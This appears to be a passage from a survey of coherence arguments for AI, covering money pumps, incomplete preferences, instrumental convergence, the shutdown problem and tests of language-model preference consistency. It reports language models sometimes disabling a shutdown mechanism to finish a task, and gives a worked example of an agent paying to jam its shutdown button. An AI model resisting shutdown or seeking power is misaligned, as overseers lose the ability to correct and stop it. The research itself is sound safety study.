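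The administrator example shows convincingly that an agent who spends money well in pursuit of a fixed goal will price that goal consistently. But the administrator starts with a numerical goal, so the example doesn't show that an agent must have one.

For uncertain outcomes, Yudkowsky in effect uses a Dutch book argument, with apples in place of money. His case for independence is a version of the swap that Ann paid for and then paid to reverse. Like his example of a preference cycle among pizza toppings, it works only against an agent who doesn't foresee the later offers. He says in a footnote that the essay contains no real coherence theorem, only intuitive arguments that one "ought to exist". For an actual theorem, he refers readers to the complete class theorem.

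He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he argues that a powerful AI would still look coherent to us. If it wasted resources only in ways too subtle for people to detect, it would make sense to treat it as if it had consistent preferences. Similarly, a weak chess player watching a champion can't find better moves than the champion's, so she should predict good moves even though the champion sometimes makes mistakes.

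The comparison supports the prediction that a powerful AI will make few mistakes that people can see. To conclude that the AI will look like an expected-utility maximiser, we also need to know that every other kind of agent makes visible mistakes.

### The argument in premises

Thornley, whose policy for agents with preferential gaps appeared earlier, set the argument out in 2023 in order to reject it. Writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, he gives it two premises and a conclusion:

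1. There are theorems by which any agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and it concerns only how the agent behaves.

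### Do any theorems support the first premise?

Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety writers cite and concluded that none of them supports the first premise. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey are not about dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorem and Cox's theorem constrain only beliefs, and the complete class theorem assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

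He also found gaps in Omohundro's derivation. Omohundro left out continuity and completeness, and without completeness he mistook the absence of cycles for transitivity. The coffee drinker who cares only about taste has no cyclic preferences but still violates transitivity. For gambles, Omohundro drew on a 1987 paper in which Green assumes every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence and claims only "a qualified bolstering" of the case for independence.

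Money-pump arguments come closer to supporting the premise. But they depend on substantive assumptions about how an agent will choose, so they are not theorems, and Thornley thinks the argument for completeness depends on a false assumption.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that this was an odd way to use the word "theorem". He said that all theorems have assumptions, and nobody lists them all when summarising a result in plain English. As an example, he gave a simple theorem of his own about an agent that has a fixed price for every move from one state of the world to another, paying for some moves and demanding payment for others. If the agent never pays more than it receives on a round trip, its preferences contain no cycles. For instance, if it would pay $3 to go from A to B and $2 to go from B to C, it must demand at least $5 to go back from C to A.

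Shah acknowledged that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. Thornley answered that the theorem excludes only cycles, which is much less than the first premise claims. The two agreed on a narrower premise: if an agent has complete and transitive preferences but cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Shah thought it harmless to leave out the condition that preferences are complete and transitive. It is hard to agree with him when the argument is about what advanced agents will be like, since completeness and transitivity are a large part of what it is meant to establish.

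Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing part by arguing that agents who avoid two kinds of loss must have complete and transitive preferences, so the complete class theorem applies to them. A trader can take pennies from an agent with cyclic preferences, he wrote. An agent who cannot compare two goods won't object to swapping them, so the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps complete a money pump.

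But an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid the loss in Yudkowsky's story without deciding how many apples an orange is worth. Suppose Alice has no exchange rate for apples and oranges, and accepts the first two trades because she cannot rank the baskets. The third trade would leave her with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is worse than the 8 apples and 1 orange she turned down at the start. Under Thornley's policy, she refuses it and keeps 2 apples and 2 oranges. If she had known about the third offer, she could have skipped the second and had 3 apples and 2 oranges.

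Yudkowsky also asked for an example of something powerful that neither looks like an expected-utility maximiser nor pursues dominated strategies. This is a reasonable request for evidence, but a failure to produce an example would not prove the first premise.

Others defended the argument by saying that the relevant results concern resources. If we may choose an agent's goals to fit whatever it does, no behaviour counts as wasteful. The results become informative when we choose in advance something we care about, such as money or energy, and ask whether the agent could have had more of it. This reasonably explains why Omohundro's and Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive. It doesn't justify the premise as stated, because an agent may have preferences about many things besides resources, and a powerful agent might acquire so many resources that it could use them badly and still achieve its goals.

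A more modest claim still holds, which is that some utility function will fit how an agent trades certain resources if the agent has complete and stable preferences, always wants more of those resources, and never wastes any. Given the further assumptions of the complete class theorem, some set of probabilities will also fit its choices under uncertainty. This result is informative about agents that already have a complete ranking, but it gives no reason to expect agents to have one. There is a further gap because no money pump supports continuity.

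In 2026 Levine still introduced von Neumann and Morgenstern's result to mathematicians as a "coherence theorem". He lists completeness among its axioms, so he avoids the mistake that Thornley objected to. But to explain why agents would satisfy the axioms, he uses the example of an agent who pays to trade its way around a cycle, the case where the argument was already strongest.

### Which losses a capable agent would avoid

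The second premise has to cover every dominated strategy. The axioms apply to all possible choices, so an agent violates them even if its only cycle of preferences is among options it will never face.

Gustafsson addresses such agents with his premise of invulnerability, under which preferences that would force a mistake in one situation are irrational in every situation. This may be a good principle for judging preferences, but we cannot use it to predict them, just as we cannot infer from a speed limit that drivers obey it on an empty road. Thornley likewise distinguishes the claim that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom from the claim that advanced AI agents will satisfy it.

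The usual reason for expecting AI agents to avoid dominated strategies is that people will put great effort into making them competent. Developers will improve the systems that perform well and abandon those that don't, and AI systems will help with the work. This process selects for performance, so it should remove the inconsistencies that make a system perform badly, but it has much less effect on inconsistencies that don't hurt performance.

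Critics of the premise think that many inconsistencies will lead to only small losses. To pump money from an AI agent, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit them, and own the things it would trade for. There are also easier ways to take an agent's money, such as lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the market than it does, and these work just as well on an expected-utility maximiser. A developer with limited time might therefore protect an agent better by teaching it to recognise fraud than by searching its preferences for cycles.

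Competition has not removed inconsistency from human institutions either. Companies compete, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce Condorcet cycles. Presumably the cycles seldom do much damage, or voting has advantages that outweigh the damage. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because board members want different things and will continue to do so. The designers of an AI system may have more freedom to change its preferences.

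Greater intelligence may not make an agent more consistent. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has discussed the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This may be because people notice and care about more differences between options, so they have more preferences to keep consistent.

Limited computing power also limits consistency. Levine considers the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, since exact updating takes a great deal of computation and the number of possible futures grows exponentially. A sequence of 20 yes-or-no decisions can go 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different ways. An agent can make the problem manageable by describing the world more coarsely, but then it ignores differences it might care about.

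These points weaken the second premise considerably, but most of them concern exploiters, and Omohundro's driver wastes fuel with no exploiter involved. An AI agent that manages a firm's deliveries might likewise pay $200 to save an hour on one route and refuse to pay $20 to save an hour on another. By reversing the two decisions, it could have saved the same hour for $180 less. If it makes such choices daily, the waste will show up in its accounts even though nobody is trying to take advantage of it. Its developers, or the agent itself, will then have a good reason to correct how much it will pay to save an hour.

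Capable agents will therefore plausibly avoid dominated strategies that come up often and leave them much worse off. If so, they may come close to maximising expected utility in those situations. A simple extension of the complete class theorem makes "close" precise. Suppose no alternative beats an agent's policy by more than ε in every state. Then, under the theorem's other assumptions, there are probabilities for which the policy's expected utility is within ε of the best available.

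In the earlier choice between an umbrella, a raincoat and nothing, for example, the raincoat gives Ann a utility of 2 in the rain and 8 if it stays dry. If she instead takes the umbrella with probability 4/9 and nothing with probability 5/9, she averages 2.67 in the rain and 8.67 if it stays dry. That is 0.67 better than the raincoat in both states, and no other mixture beats the raincoat by more than that in both. At a one-third chance of rain, the raincoat has an expected utility of 6, while the umbrella and nothing each have 6.67. So the raincoat is not the best choice at any chance of rain, but at this one it is within 0.67 of the best.

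The extension covers only situations where the agent's losses are known to be small. An agent that had learned to avoid waste in deliveries might still have cyclic preferences among options it had never considered. Omohundro answered that a self-improving system would examine those options too, but it would have to expect the search to save more resources than it used.

### Pressure towards coherence

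In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, defended the weaker claim that there is pressure for advanced AI systems to become more coherent. Shah had objected that coherence arguments allow any behaviour, since some utility function will fit it. Grace replied that the arguments can be informative without ruling out any behaviour, as long as they make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

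In her example, an AI assistant accepts a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant wants its user to have a good membership and to keep her money, but weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could suppose that it wanted exactly this sequence of deals.

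Grace identifies three sources of pressure toward coherence. An agent may reform its own preferences, the people or processes that create it may make it more coherent, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She focuses on self-reform and expects the others to be similar, but they differ in ways that affect the argument.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she is the main author, sets out roughly what an agent needs to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the prospect of losing must motivate the agent to become coherent. These conditions are demanding, since an agent may have no list of its preferences to check for cycles. The pressure to become coherent also doesn't apply to a system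 that has no preferences in the relevant sense.

Developers want a system that does what they want, not coherence for its own sake. Grace imagines a person who refuses to buy a red ball for $13, but whose AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be perfectly coherent, since it may value red balls more on Tuesdays, but its owner still has a reason to change it. Changing a system to match its developers' preferences will make it more coherent only if those preferences are more coherent than the system's. People's preferences often shift with the wording of a question, so a system that learned from their judgments might pick up their inconsistencies.

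Reinforcement learning, a common training method, also seems to push agents toward coherence. Developers score an agent's actions with a numerical reward and adjust the agent so that it earns more. Numbers can always be ranked, so the reward is a complete and transitive standard. Levine gives this, along with competition, as a reason to expect agents that look like maximisers. But he notes that an agent trained this way often doesn't adopt the reward as its own goal, especially when it works in conditions unlike those of its training. Training on a coherent reward therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will be coherent.

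The pressure from competition depends on how often inconsistency leads to losses, and evidence about people suggests this varies a lot. Students stopped making preference reversals within a few rounds when an experimenter took their money each time, but not when they traded in an ordinary market. Grace observes that hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution have not stopped people from choosing inconsistently in Allais's problem. She adds that we can infer little from this about how quickly machines will change, because that depends on how easily an agent can alter itself.

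She therefore concludes only that the pressure exists, all else being equal, and AI Impacts allows that it may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant". This conclusion is much easier to defend than the claim that advanced agents will be expected-utility maximisers, but much less useful for predicting what any particular system will do.

### Would an incoherent agent want to change?

Pressure from within the agent to become coherent depends on the agent regarding its losses as losses. Grace writes in a footnote that it isn't clear whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards. An agent with cyclic preferences pays for each trade because it considers the trade an improvement, so it could conclude that it has paid for a series of improvements and that losing the money was good.

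An agent has inconsistent preferences if it is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can trade $2 for an apple and the apple for $1 without objecting to either step, so $2 is worth no more to it than $1 in those trades. If it values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth one apple at one rate and two apples at the other. The inconsistency spreads to everything the agent compares with apples or money, much as one contradiction in logic allows someone to prove anything.

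The agent may also prefer $2 to $1 when it compares them directly. Two of its attitudes then conflict, and, as Tversky and Kahneman complained, consistency alone doesn't determine which should prevail. The agent could keep its preference for more money and settle on one price for apples, or keep both prices and stop caring about the extra dollar.

In practice the first seems far more likely. Agents usually hold some preferences more firmly than others. People who lost money on preference reversals changed their prices instead of deciding that money was worthless. Grace expects AI agents to behave similarly. An agent that treats a red ball as worth anything from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as 12, and is very unlikely to develop a desire to ride a dolphin. This is a reasonable guess, but it relies on agents having some firm preferences to begin with.

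Making an agent's preferences coherent can also leave it worse off by its present standards. Suppose an AI agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is designing its successor. If it removes the cycle by having the successor prefer A to C, the successor will sometimes pay to exchange C for A, which the first agent considers worse. The first agent has to weigh these payments against what it now loses by trading around the cycle. If it often goes around the cycle, it should accept the change, and it can lose less by reversing whichever of the three preferences matters least to it. But if it never faces the three options together, it has reason to give its successor the same preferences.

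An agent with preferential gaps has even less reason to change, since Thornley's policy already protects it from such losses if it knows what offers are coming. Its developers may also want its preferences to stay incomplete. Thornley has proposed training AI agents to have incomplete preferences because he thinks such agents could be made to let people shut them down.

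## What follows from calling an agent a utility maximiser

Thornley, writing as EJT, notes that authors who expect advanced AI agents to be representable as expected-utility maximisers typically go on to predict that these agents will acquire power and resources, resist being shut down, and appear to pursue goals. These predictions need a separate argument, because an agent can maximise expected utility without having anything that people would normally call a goal.

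### Every behaviour maximises something

Shah made this objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* in 2018. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it runs for three steps and can twitch left (L) or right (R) at each. It starts with a left twitch and then alternates, so it produces LRL, one of the 2³ = 8 possible histories.

We can define a utility function that gives 1 point for each step at which the robot does what its rule prescribes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 for any other step. LRL scores 3. If the first twitch were to the right, the rule would prescribe left and then right, so RLR scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. LLL scores 1. Only LRL scores 3, so the robot maximises this function.

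The same construction works for any rule. A complete rule for three steps specifies the first twitch, the second twitch after each of the two possible first twitches, and the third after each of the four possible pairs, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decisions. There are 2⁷ = 128 such rules, and each gets a perfect score from the function built for it. Knowing that the robot maximises some utility function therefore doesn't exclude any of them.

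The construction needs one change if the robot can affect how long it runs. Suppose a wrong first twitch would keep it going for six steps instead of three. It would miss the point for the first step but earn 5 for the others, more than the 3 it would get by following the rule. To prevent this, the function must give no points for any step after the first departure from the rule.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out such functions. Most of its axioms concern gambles, and this robot faces none. Shah points out that without chance, the axioms require little more than a transitive ranking, and anyone can produce one by ranking the history the robot chose above all others.

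Shah leaves the meaning of "goal-directed" to intuition, but the twitching robot clearly isn't goal-directed, and neither is an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Nobody can exploit either of them, since it is hard to see what they would count as a loss. Shah argues that such an agent could still be intelligent, because it might predict the world very accurately and not use its predictions when it acts. He agrees that no one would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build agents and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

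Shah also thinks the usual argument that utility maximisers are dangerous would imply that every behaviour leads to catastrophe, because it says that maximising a slightly wrong utility function is catastrophic, and every behaviour maximises some function. But a slightly wrong function can be far from catastrophic. For example, a function that gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest can be slightly wrong by giving 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that he missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

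### Which assumptions restore the content

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. Whether this agent maximises expected utility depends on which inputs its utility function may have.

| Assumption about the agent's utility | Does the round trip maximise it? | What we can predict |
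|---|---|---|
| It may depend on the whole history | Yes, if the function gives 1 to exactly this trip | Nothing |
| It depends only on the final city and the money left | Yes, if the agent wants to be $150 poorer | The agent would be just as happy to burn $150 at home |
| It depends only on those two things, and more money is better | No, because staying at home leaves the agent with $150 more | An agent like this would not make the trip |
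| More money is better, but the journey may count too | Yes, if the journey is worth at least $150 to the agent | It will refuse if the fare rises far enough |
| It must have a short description | Yes, for example if the agent likes to keep moving | It will probably travel again |

People who call the trip a mistake usually have the third row in mind, which assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes and that it cares about money. Neither assumption alone makes the trip a mistake. An agent that cares only about outcomes could want to be poor, and a tourist who cares about money may still spend it for the sake of travelling.

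Simplicity favours utility functions that cover new cases over functions that only list what has already happened, but it doesn't show that the agent has made a mistake. Shah expects an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function has to be fairly simple for a machine to store it. A list of the right twitch after every possible history needs only 7 entries for three steps, but for 30 steps it needs 2³⁰ − 1, which is more than a billion. A simple function can still fit the twitching robot, though, because "one point for each change of direction" is shorter than a description of most goals anyone would worry about.

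Ngo tried to state the outcome assumption precisely. In his first definition, an outcome is a snapshot of the world at an instant. The utility of being in a state is a fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. Write V for this utility, measured in dollars. If the traveller could have stayed put each time, her three choices imply

V(San Jose) − 50 ≥ V(San Francisco),

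V(Berkeley) − 50 ≥ V(San Jose),

V(San Francisco) − 50 ≥ V(Berkeley).

Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives −150 ≥ 0, which is false, so no such V exists. In Ngo's second definition, an outcome is the entire course of the universe, so no set of choices is incoherent.

He doubts that the first definition can support predictions about AI. No coherence theorem requires an agent's utility to depend on snapshots or to stay the same over time. He grants that very intelligent agents would keep their utility functions stable, since an agent that is good at getting what it wants would lose a lot by coming to want something else.

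He is more worried about the reasonable goals that snapshots leave out. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to show whether she succeeded, because records can disappear or be false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied if she played only the last note and falsely believed she had played the rest. People who care about keeping promises or acting honestly also care about how events unfold.

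Finally, the traveller comes home slightly older and with memories of the trip. If such differences count, the traveller never returns to the same state, so even comparing snapshots can't reveal a cycle. No coherence theorem rules out caring about these differences. Ngo concluded that formal coherence should be abandoned as a predictor of real behaviour and replaced with an openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, but that he still stood by the post's overall argument.

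His conclusion seems too strong for agents whose purpose we know. If a company deploys an agent to make money, and the agent pays $150 to end up where it started, the company can reasonably call that waste without settling whether the agent enjoyed the ride, because it knows what it wanted the agent to care about. People who expect AI agents to care about outcomes often argue similarly that developers reward agents for results, so training would remove a taste for going round in circles. That is a good reason to expect outcome-based preferences, but it comes from how developers train agents, as Shah's objection requires.

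### Grace's answer

Grace argued that coherence can make some behaviours more likely than others. She also replied to Shah that a creature isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function for it, since coherence is a relation between the creature's behaviour and what it actually believes and prefers.

She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying the evening. The other is stuck arguing over whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. From outside, the cars look the same, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settles the argument. Similarly, a twitching creature might have conflicting preferences. If it can notice and correct the conflict, its behaviour will change, even though a utility function already fitted the twitching.

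Grace also guesses that agents tend to become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. A company that rotates among three chief executives with different plans will waste much of its effort undoing earlier work. An agent that removes such conflicts pushes more forcefully for whatever it still wants. She thinks it would rarely end up wanting a particular series of twitches, because AI systems with anything like preferences will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks.

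This argument counters the claim that coherence implies nothing about behaviour. But it holds only if the system has preferences distinct from its behaviour, and those preferences are mostly about ordinary outcomes to begin with. Grace acknowledges that Shah may have meant only that a coherent agent without goals is possible, and she agrees with that.

### From goals to power

Suppose, then, that an agent does care about outcomes. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that most capable agents will pursue some of the same things, such as staying in existence and having resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) examines how much of this claim holds without assuming much about the agent's goals or surroundings.

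Tarsney's agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Each strategy the agent could pick gives a lottery over those outcomes, so the set of lotteries it could still bring about describes its position at any point in the tree. Tarsney understands power as having a wider range of these lotteries available.

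The agent maximises expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption and says he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation will remove every other kind of agent. To represent ignorance of its goals, he draws its utility function at random under three conditions:

- No outcome is favoured in advance, so swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability the same.
- No region of possible utility functions has probability zero.
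- The agent almost surely isn't indifferent among all outcomes.

The three holidays from earlier can serve as outcomes. Suppose an agent must choose between a ticket to the seaside and a voucher for either the seaside or the mountains. Ignoring ties, there is a 1/2 chance that it prefers the mountains, in which case it takes the voucher. Otherwise the ticket and the voucher are equally good, and it picks one at random. It therefore takes the voucher with probability

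1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

An agent that can either choose any one of the three holidays or enter a lottery with an equal chance of each will choose for itself unless it is indifferent among all three, because the highest of the three utilities is otherwise above their average. Tarsney proves general results of this kind for four ways of comparing power.

| Position A gives more power than position B if … | A random agent is … |
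|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more | more likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range, so A extends it in every direction | almost certain to choose A |
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and more, once the outcomes are suitably relabelled | at least as likely to choose A |
| B's lotteries all lie strictly inside A's range once the outcomes are suitably relabelled | more likely to choose A |

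These results cover several familiar examples. A destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery. If it survives, it can usually bring about the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as much power. Free information never removes an option, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The results apply less well to money and computing power, which don't help with every end. When A extends B's range in every direction, the agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach A.

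But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose position A lets the agent rule out one of three holidays and leaves an even chance of the other two. Position B lets it pick one holiday to have a 3/5 chance, and the others have a 1/5 chance each. An agent that is easy to please gives one holiday utility 0 and the other two utility 1.

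A: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1

B: 3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 = 4/5

An agent that is hard to please gives 1 to one holiday and 0 to the others.

A: 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

B: 3/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 0 + 1/5 × 0 = 3/5

The first agent wants the power to avoid the worst holiday, and the second wants the power to get the best one. We can't predict which position a random agent will prefer without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

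Tarsney concludes that the claim about power has some truth to it but may be of limited use for prediction. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can have a higher expected utility than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future agents live among many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and closes off attractive options, we may learn little about them from the results.

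The theorems apply less well to agents like the twitching robot. If every detail of a history counts as part of the outcome, two branches of a tree never lead to the same outcome, so neither can offer everything the other does, and the first two comparisons in the table are useless for such an agent. Tarsney also leaves open how likely actual AI agents are to have goals resembling random ones. Developers choose what to train for, and an agent's aversion to seeking power might outweigh the usefulness of having it. One agent's power also doesn't always come at another's expense. For example, if a group of friends would all defer to anyone's choice of pizza, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

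### Agents built to lack a preference about shutdown

If caring about outcomes gives an agent reasons to stay in operation, designers could try to change how it compares outcomes. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. Thornley proved two results that make this difficult for ordinary agents. The first is that an agent with a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. The second is that any agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have such a preference.

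He proposes giving the agent preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown. The agent prefers earning $100 to earning $90 when both trajectories end on the second day, but it has a preferential gap between any trajectory that ends on the first day and any that ends on the second.

Suppose an agent that trades for its owner can pay $10 to jam the button.

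| | Earnings if shut down after day 1 | Earnings if shut down after day 2 | Chance of lasting until day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | $50 | $100 | 50% |
| Pay to jam it | $40 | $90 | 90% |

An agent that maximises expected earnings compares

0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75 with 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85,

and jams the button. Thornley's agent compares the options one length at a time. Leaving the button alone earns more if the shutdown comes after day 1 and more if it comes after day 2. A better chance of a longer run is worth nothing to the agent, so it doesn't pay.

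A preferential gap lets the agent want more money at every trajectory length and still have no preference about length. Indifference would not allow this. If the agent were indifferent between $50 on a short trajectory and $100 on a long one, and also between $51 on a short one and the same $100, transitivity would make it indifferent between $50 and $51 on a short trajectory, so it would stop caring about money.

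However, a gap between long and short trajectories doesn't by itself guarantee that the agent will choose correctly between gambles. Jamming the button raises the chance of a long trajectory and lowers the chance of a short one, and an agent with this gap could lack a preference between jamming and not jamming. The design therefore also needs a rule that the agent compares options length by length, and training has to produce both the gap and the rule.

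In 2024 Thornley and colleagues reported a first test with simple agents that collected coins in small grid worlds. An agent could choose a shorter or longer episode, and its reward shrank when it kept choosing the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while collecting coins effectively at each length. A numerical reward can therefore produce the intended pattern in a very simple setting. The result is weak evidence about advanced agents, because an agent can choose randomly for reasons other than a lack of preference. Shah's construction implies that a utility function over the whole series of episodes would also fit this behaviour.

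The design has other difficulties. If the agent loses nothing by jamming the shutdown button, comparing only trajectories of the same length gives it no reason not to. If a breakdown also counts as ending a trajectory, the agent won't spend even a dollar on maintenance to prevent one, so its designers need to distinguish accidents from deliberate shutdowns. An agent that avoids money pumps by remembering the options it has turned down can gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, so designers may have to limit how far back it remembers.

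Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that an AI assistant must allow for incomplete preferences in the person it serves. In their model, the assistant tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must learn from her choices. Developers often train language models on people's choices between two answers, and people must pick one even if they can't compare them. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick differently the next time, so the assistant will take her for an imperfect reasoner. That matters because, in the model, an assistant always stays under the supervision of a fully rational person, but stays under the supervision of an imperfect one only if it accounts for its uncertainty about what she wants.

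For shutdown, they give up continuity instead. If evading a shutdown instruction subtracts 50 points from an assistant's task score, the assistant will evade it whenever doing so gains more than 50 points, and a larger finite penalty only raises that threshold. They propose giving the instruction lexical priority, so that the assistant first considers whether an action obeys the instruction and compares task scores only among actions that obey it equally well. The assistant's preferences should then depend on whether the person has said "shut down" or "carry on", and they acknowledge that this dependence is hard to learn from preference data.

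The problem has already appeared in practice. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

Lexical priority removes the incentive to trade obedience for a better result, but it raises the continuity problem again. If every action carries a tiny risk of interfering with a shutdown, an assistant that also applied the priority to risks would give up any amount of useful work to reduce that risk slightly. Thornley's agent would not, because it does not value being shut down either.

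## How consistent the choices of today's AI models are

The coherence argument predicts that AI systems will become more consistent as they become more capable. Researchers can test this on language models, the systems behind chatbots, by asking them to make thousands of choices between outcomes. The best-known results seem to support the prediction, but they depend on how the researchers posed the questions and analyzed the answers.

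### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid striking the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The models, none newer than 2024, included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each model had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments it answered each question ten times, and the researchers pooled its answers over both orders of the options.

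They then fitted a model of choice named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and each comparison draws a fresh value for it from a bell curve. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If a horse averages 1, a kayak averages 0 and both have a spread of 0.5, the distance is 1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.41, and the model chooses the horse 92% of the time. The fitted utilities predicted a model's choices better the higher it scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects that served as the measure of capability.

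To test transitivity, Mazeika and colleagues drew three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's answers would form a cycle. Tossing a coin for every answer would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because 2 of the 8 possible sets of answers are cycles. For the largest models, the figure was below 1%. Random triples are an easy test, though, because they can contain outcomes as different as a kayak, an asteroid and a fall in poverty, and hardly anyone would form a cycle among those. Tversky found cycles in people only by using gambles with closely spaced prizes and probabilities.

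To test whether models follow expected utility, the researchers treated a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, as one more outcome, fitted a utility to it, and compared that with the average utility of its prizes. The gap between the two was smaller in more capable models. The same was true when a model had to supply the odds itself, as with "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", which could mean any of several candidates. For these outcomes, the correlation between the gap and the MMLU score was −0.68.

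This is only an indirect test of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale comes from choices between gambles, whereas the scale here comes from how often a model changes its answer. An agent could obey all four axioms and still show a gap if the randomness in its answers didn't follow the assumed bell curve. And a model with a small average gap could still follow Allais's pattern in particular gambles.

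### Option order and the chance to decline

Mazeika and colleagues used how decisively a model chose as a proxy for completeness, and found that larger models were more decisive. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report that it can't rank the options. It is in the same position as Ann, who will eventually take either the egg or the album.

Choices between options of similar value are hard to interpret. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first, though it picked $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the first option as the model's way of expressing indifference, and they average its answers over both orders, which counts this pattern as a 50–50 preference. Averaging made the fitted utilities markedly better at predicting other choices, which they take as strong evidence for their interpretation.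 But averaging would also improve the fit if a meaningless bias towards the first option tipped close decisions.

The example also doesn't show whether GPT-4o is indifferent between $3,000 and the car or has a preferential gap. The sweetening test requires a small improvement to one option. If GPT-4o were indifferent, it should choose $3,100 over the car in either order. If it still picked whichever option came first at $3,100 and $3,500, that would suggest a gap. A jump to $10,000 could lead it to choose the money whether it was indifferent or had a gap.

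*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing an option. When asked directly about their preferences, the models gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. In concrete scenarios, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly chose an option, while versions of Mistral 3 8B almost never did. Forcing a choice therefore often makes a model state a preference it otherwise wouldn't. Some of these answers are consistent with completeness, since "equal preference" expresses indifference and "depends" may be a sensible response to a question that leaves out relevant details.

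Models also have trouble recognising gaps in someone else's preferences. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave two models a list of preferences and asked them to compare bundles that the list did not rank. The models almost never answered that the comparison was undecided, although they correctly answered every matched question that had a definite answer. This tested the models' reasoning and not their own preferences, but it is a reason not to treat a model's readiness to rank everything as a sign that it has a complete ranking.

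### Changes of wording

Mazeika and colleagues also checked a form of invariance. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the punctuation and spelling, rephrased the request, relabelled the options, and placed the questions after long passages about software problems. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities from the different versions correlated strongly.

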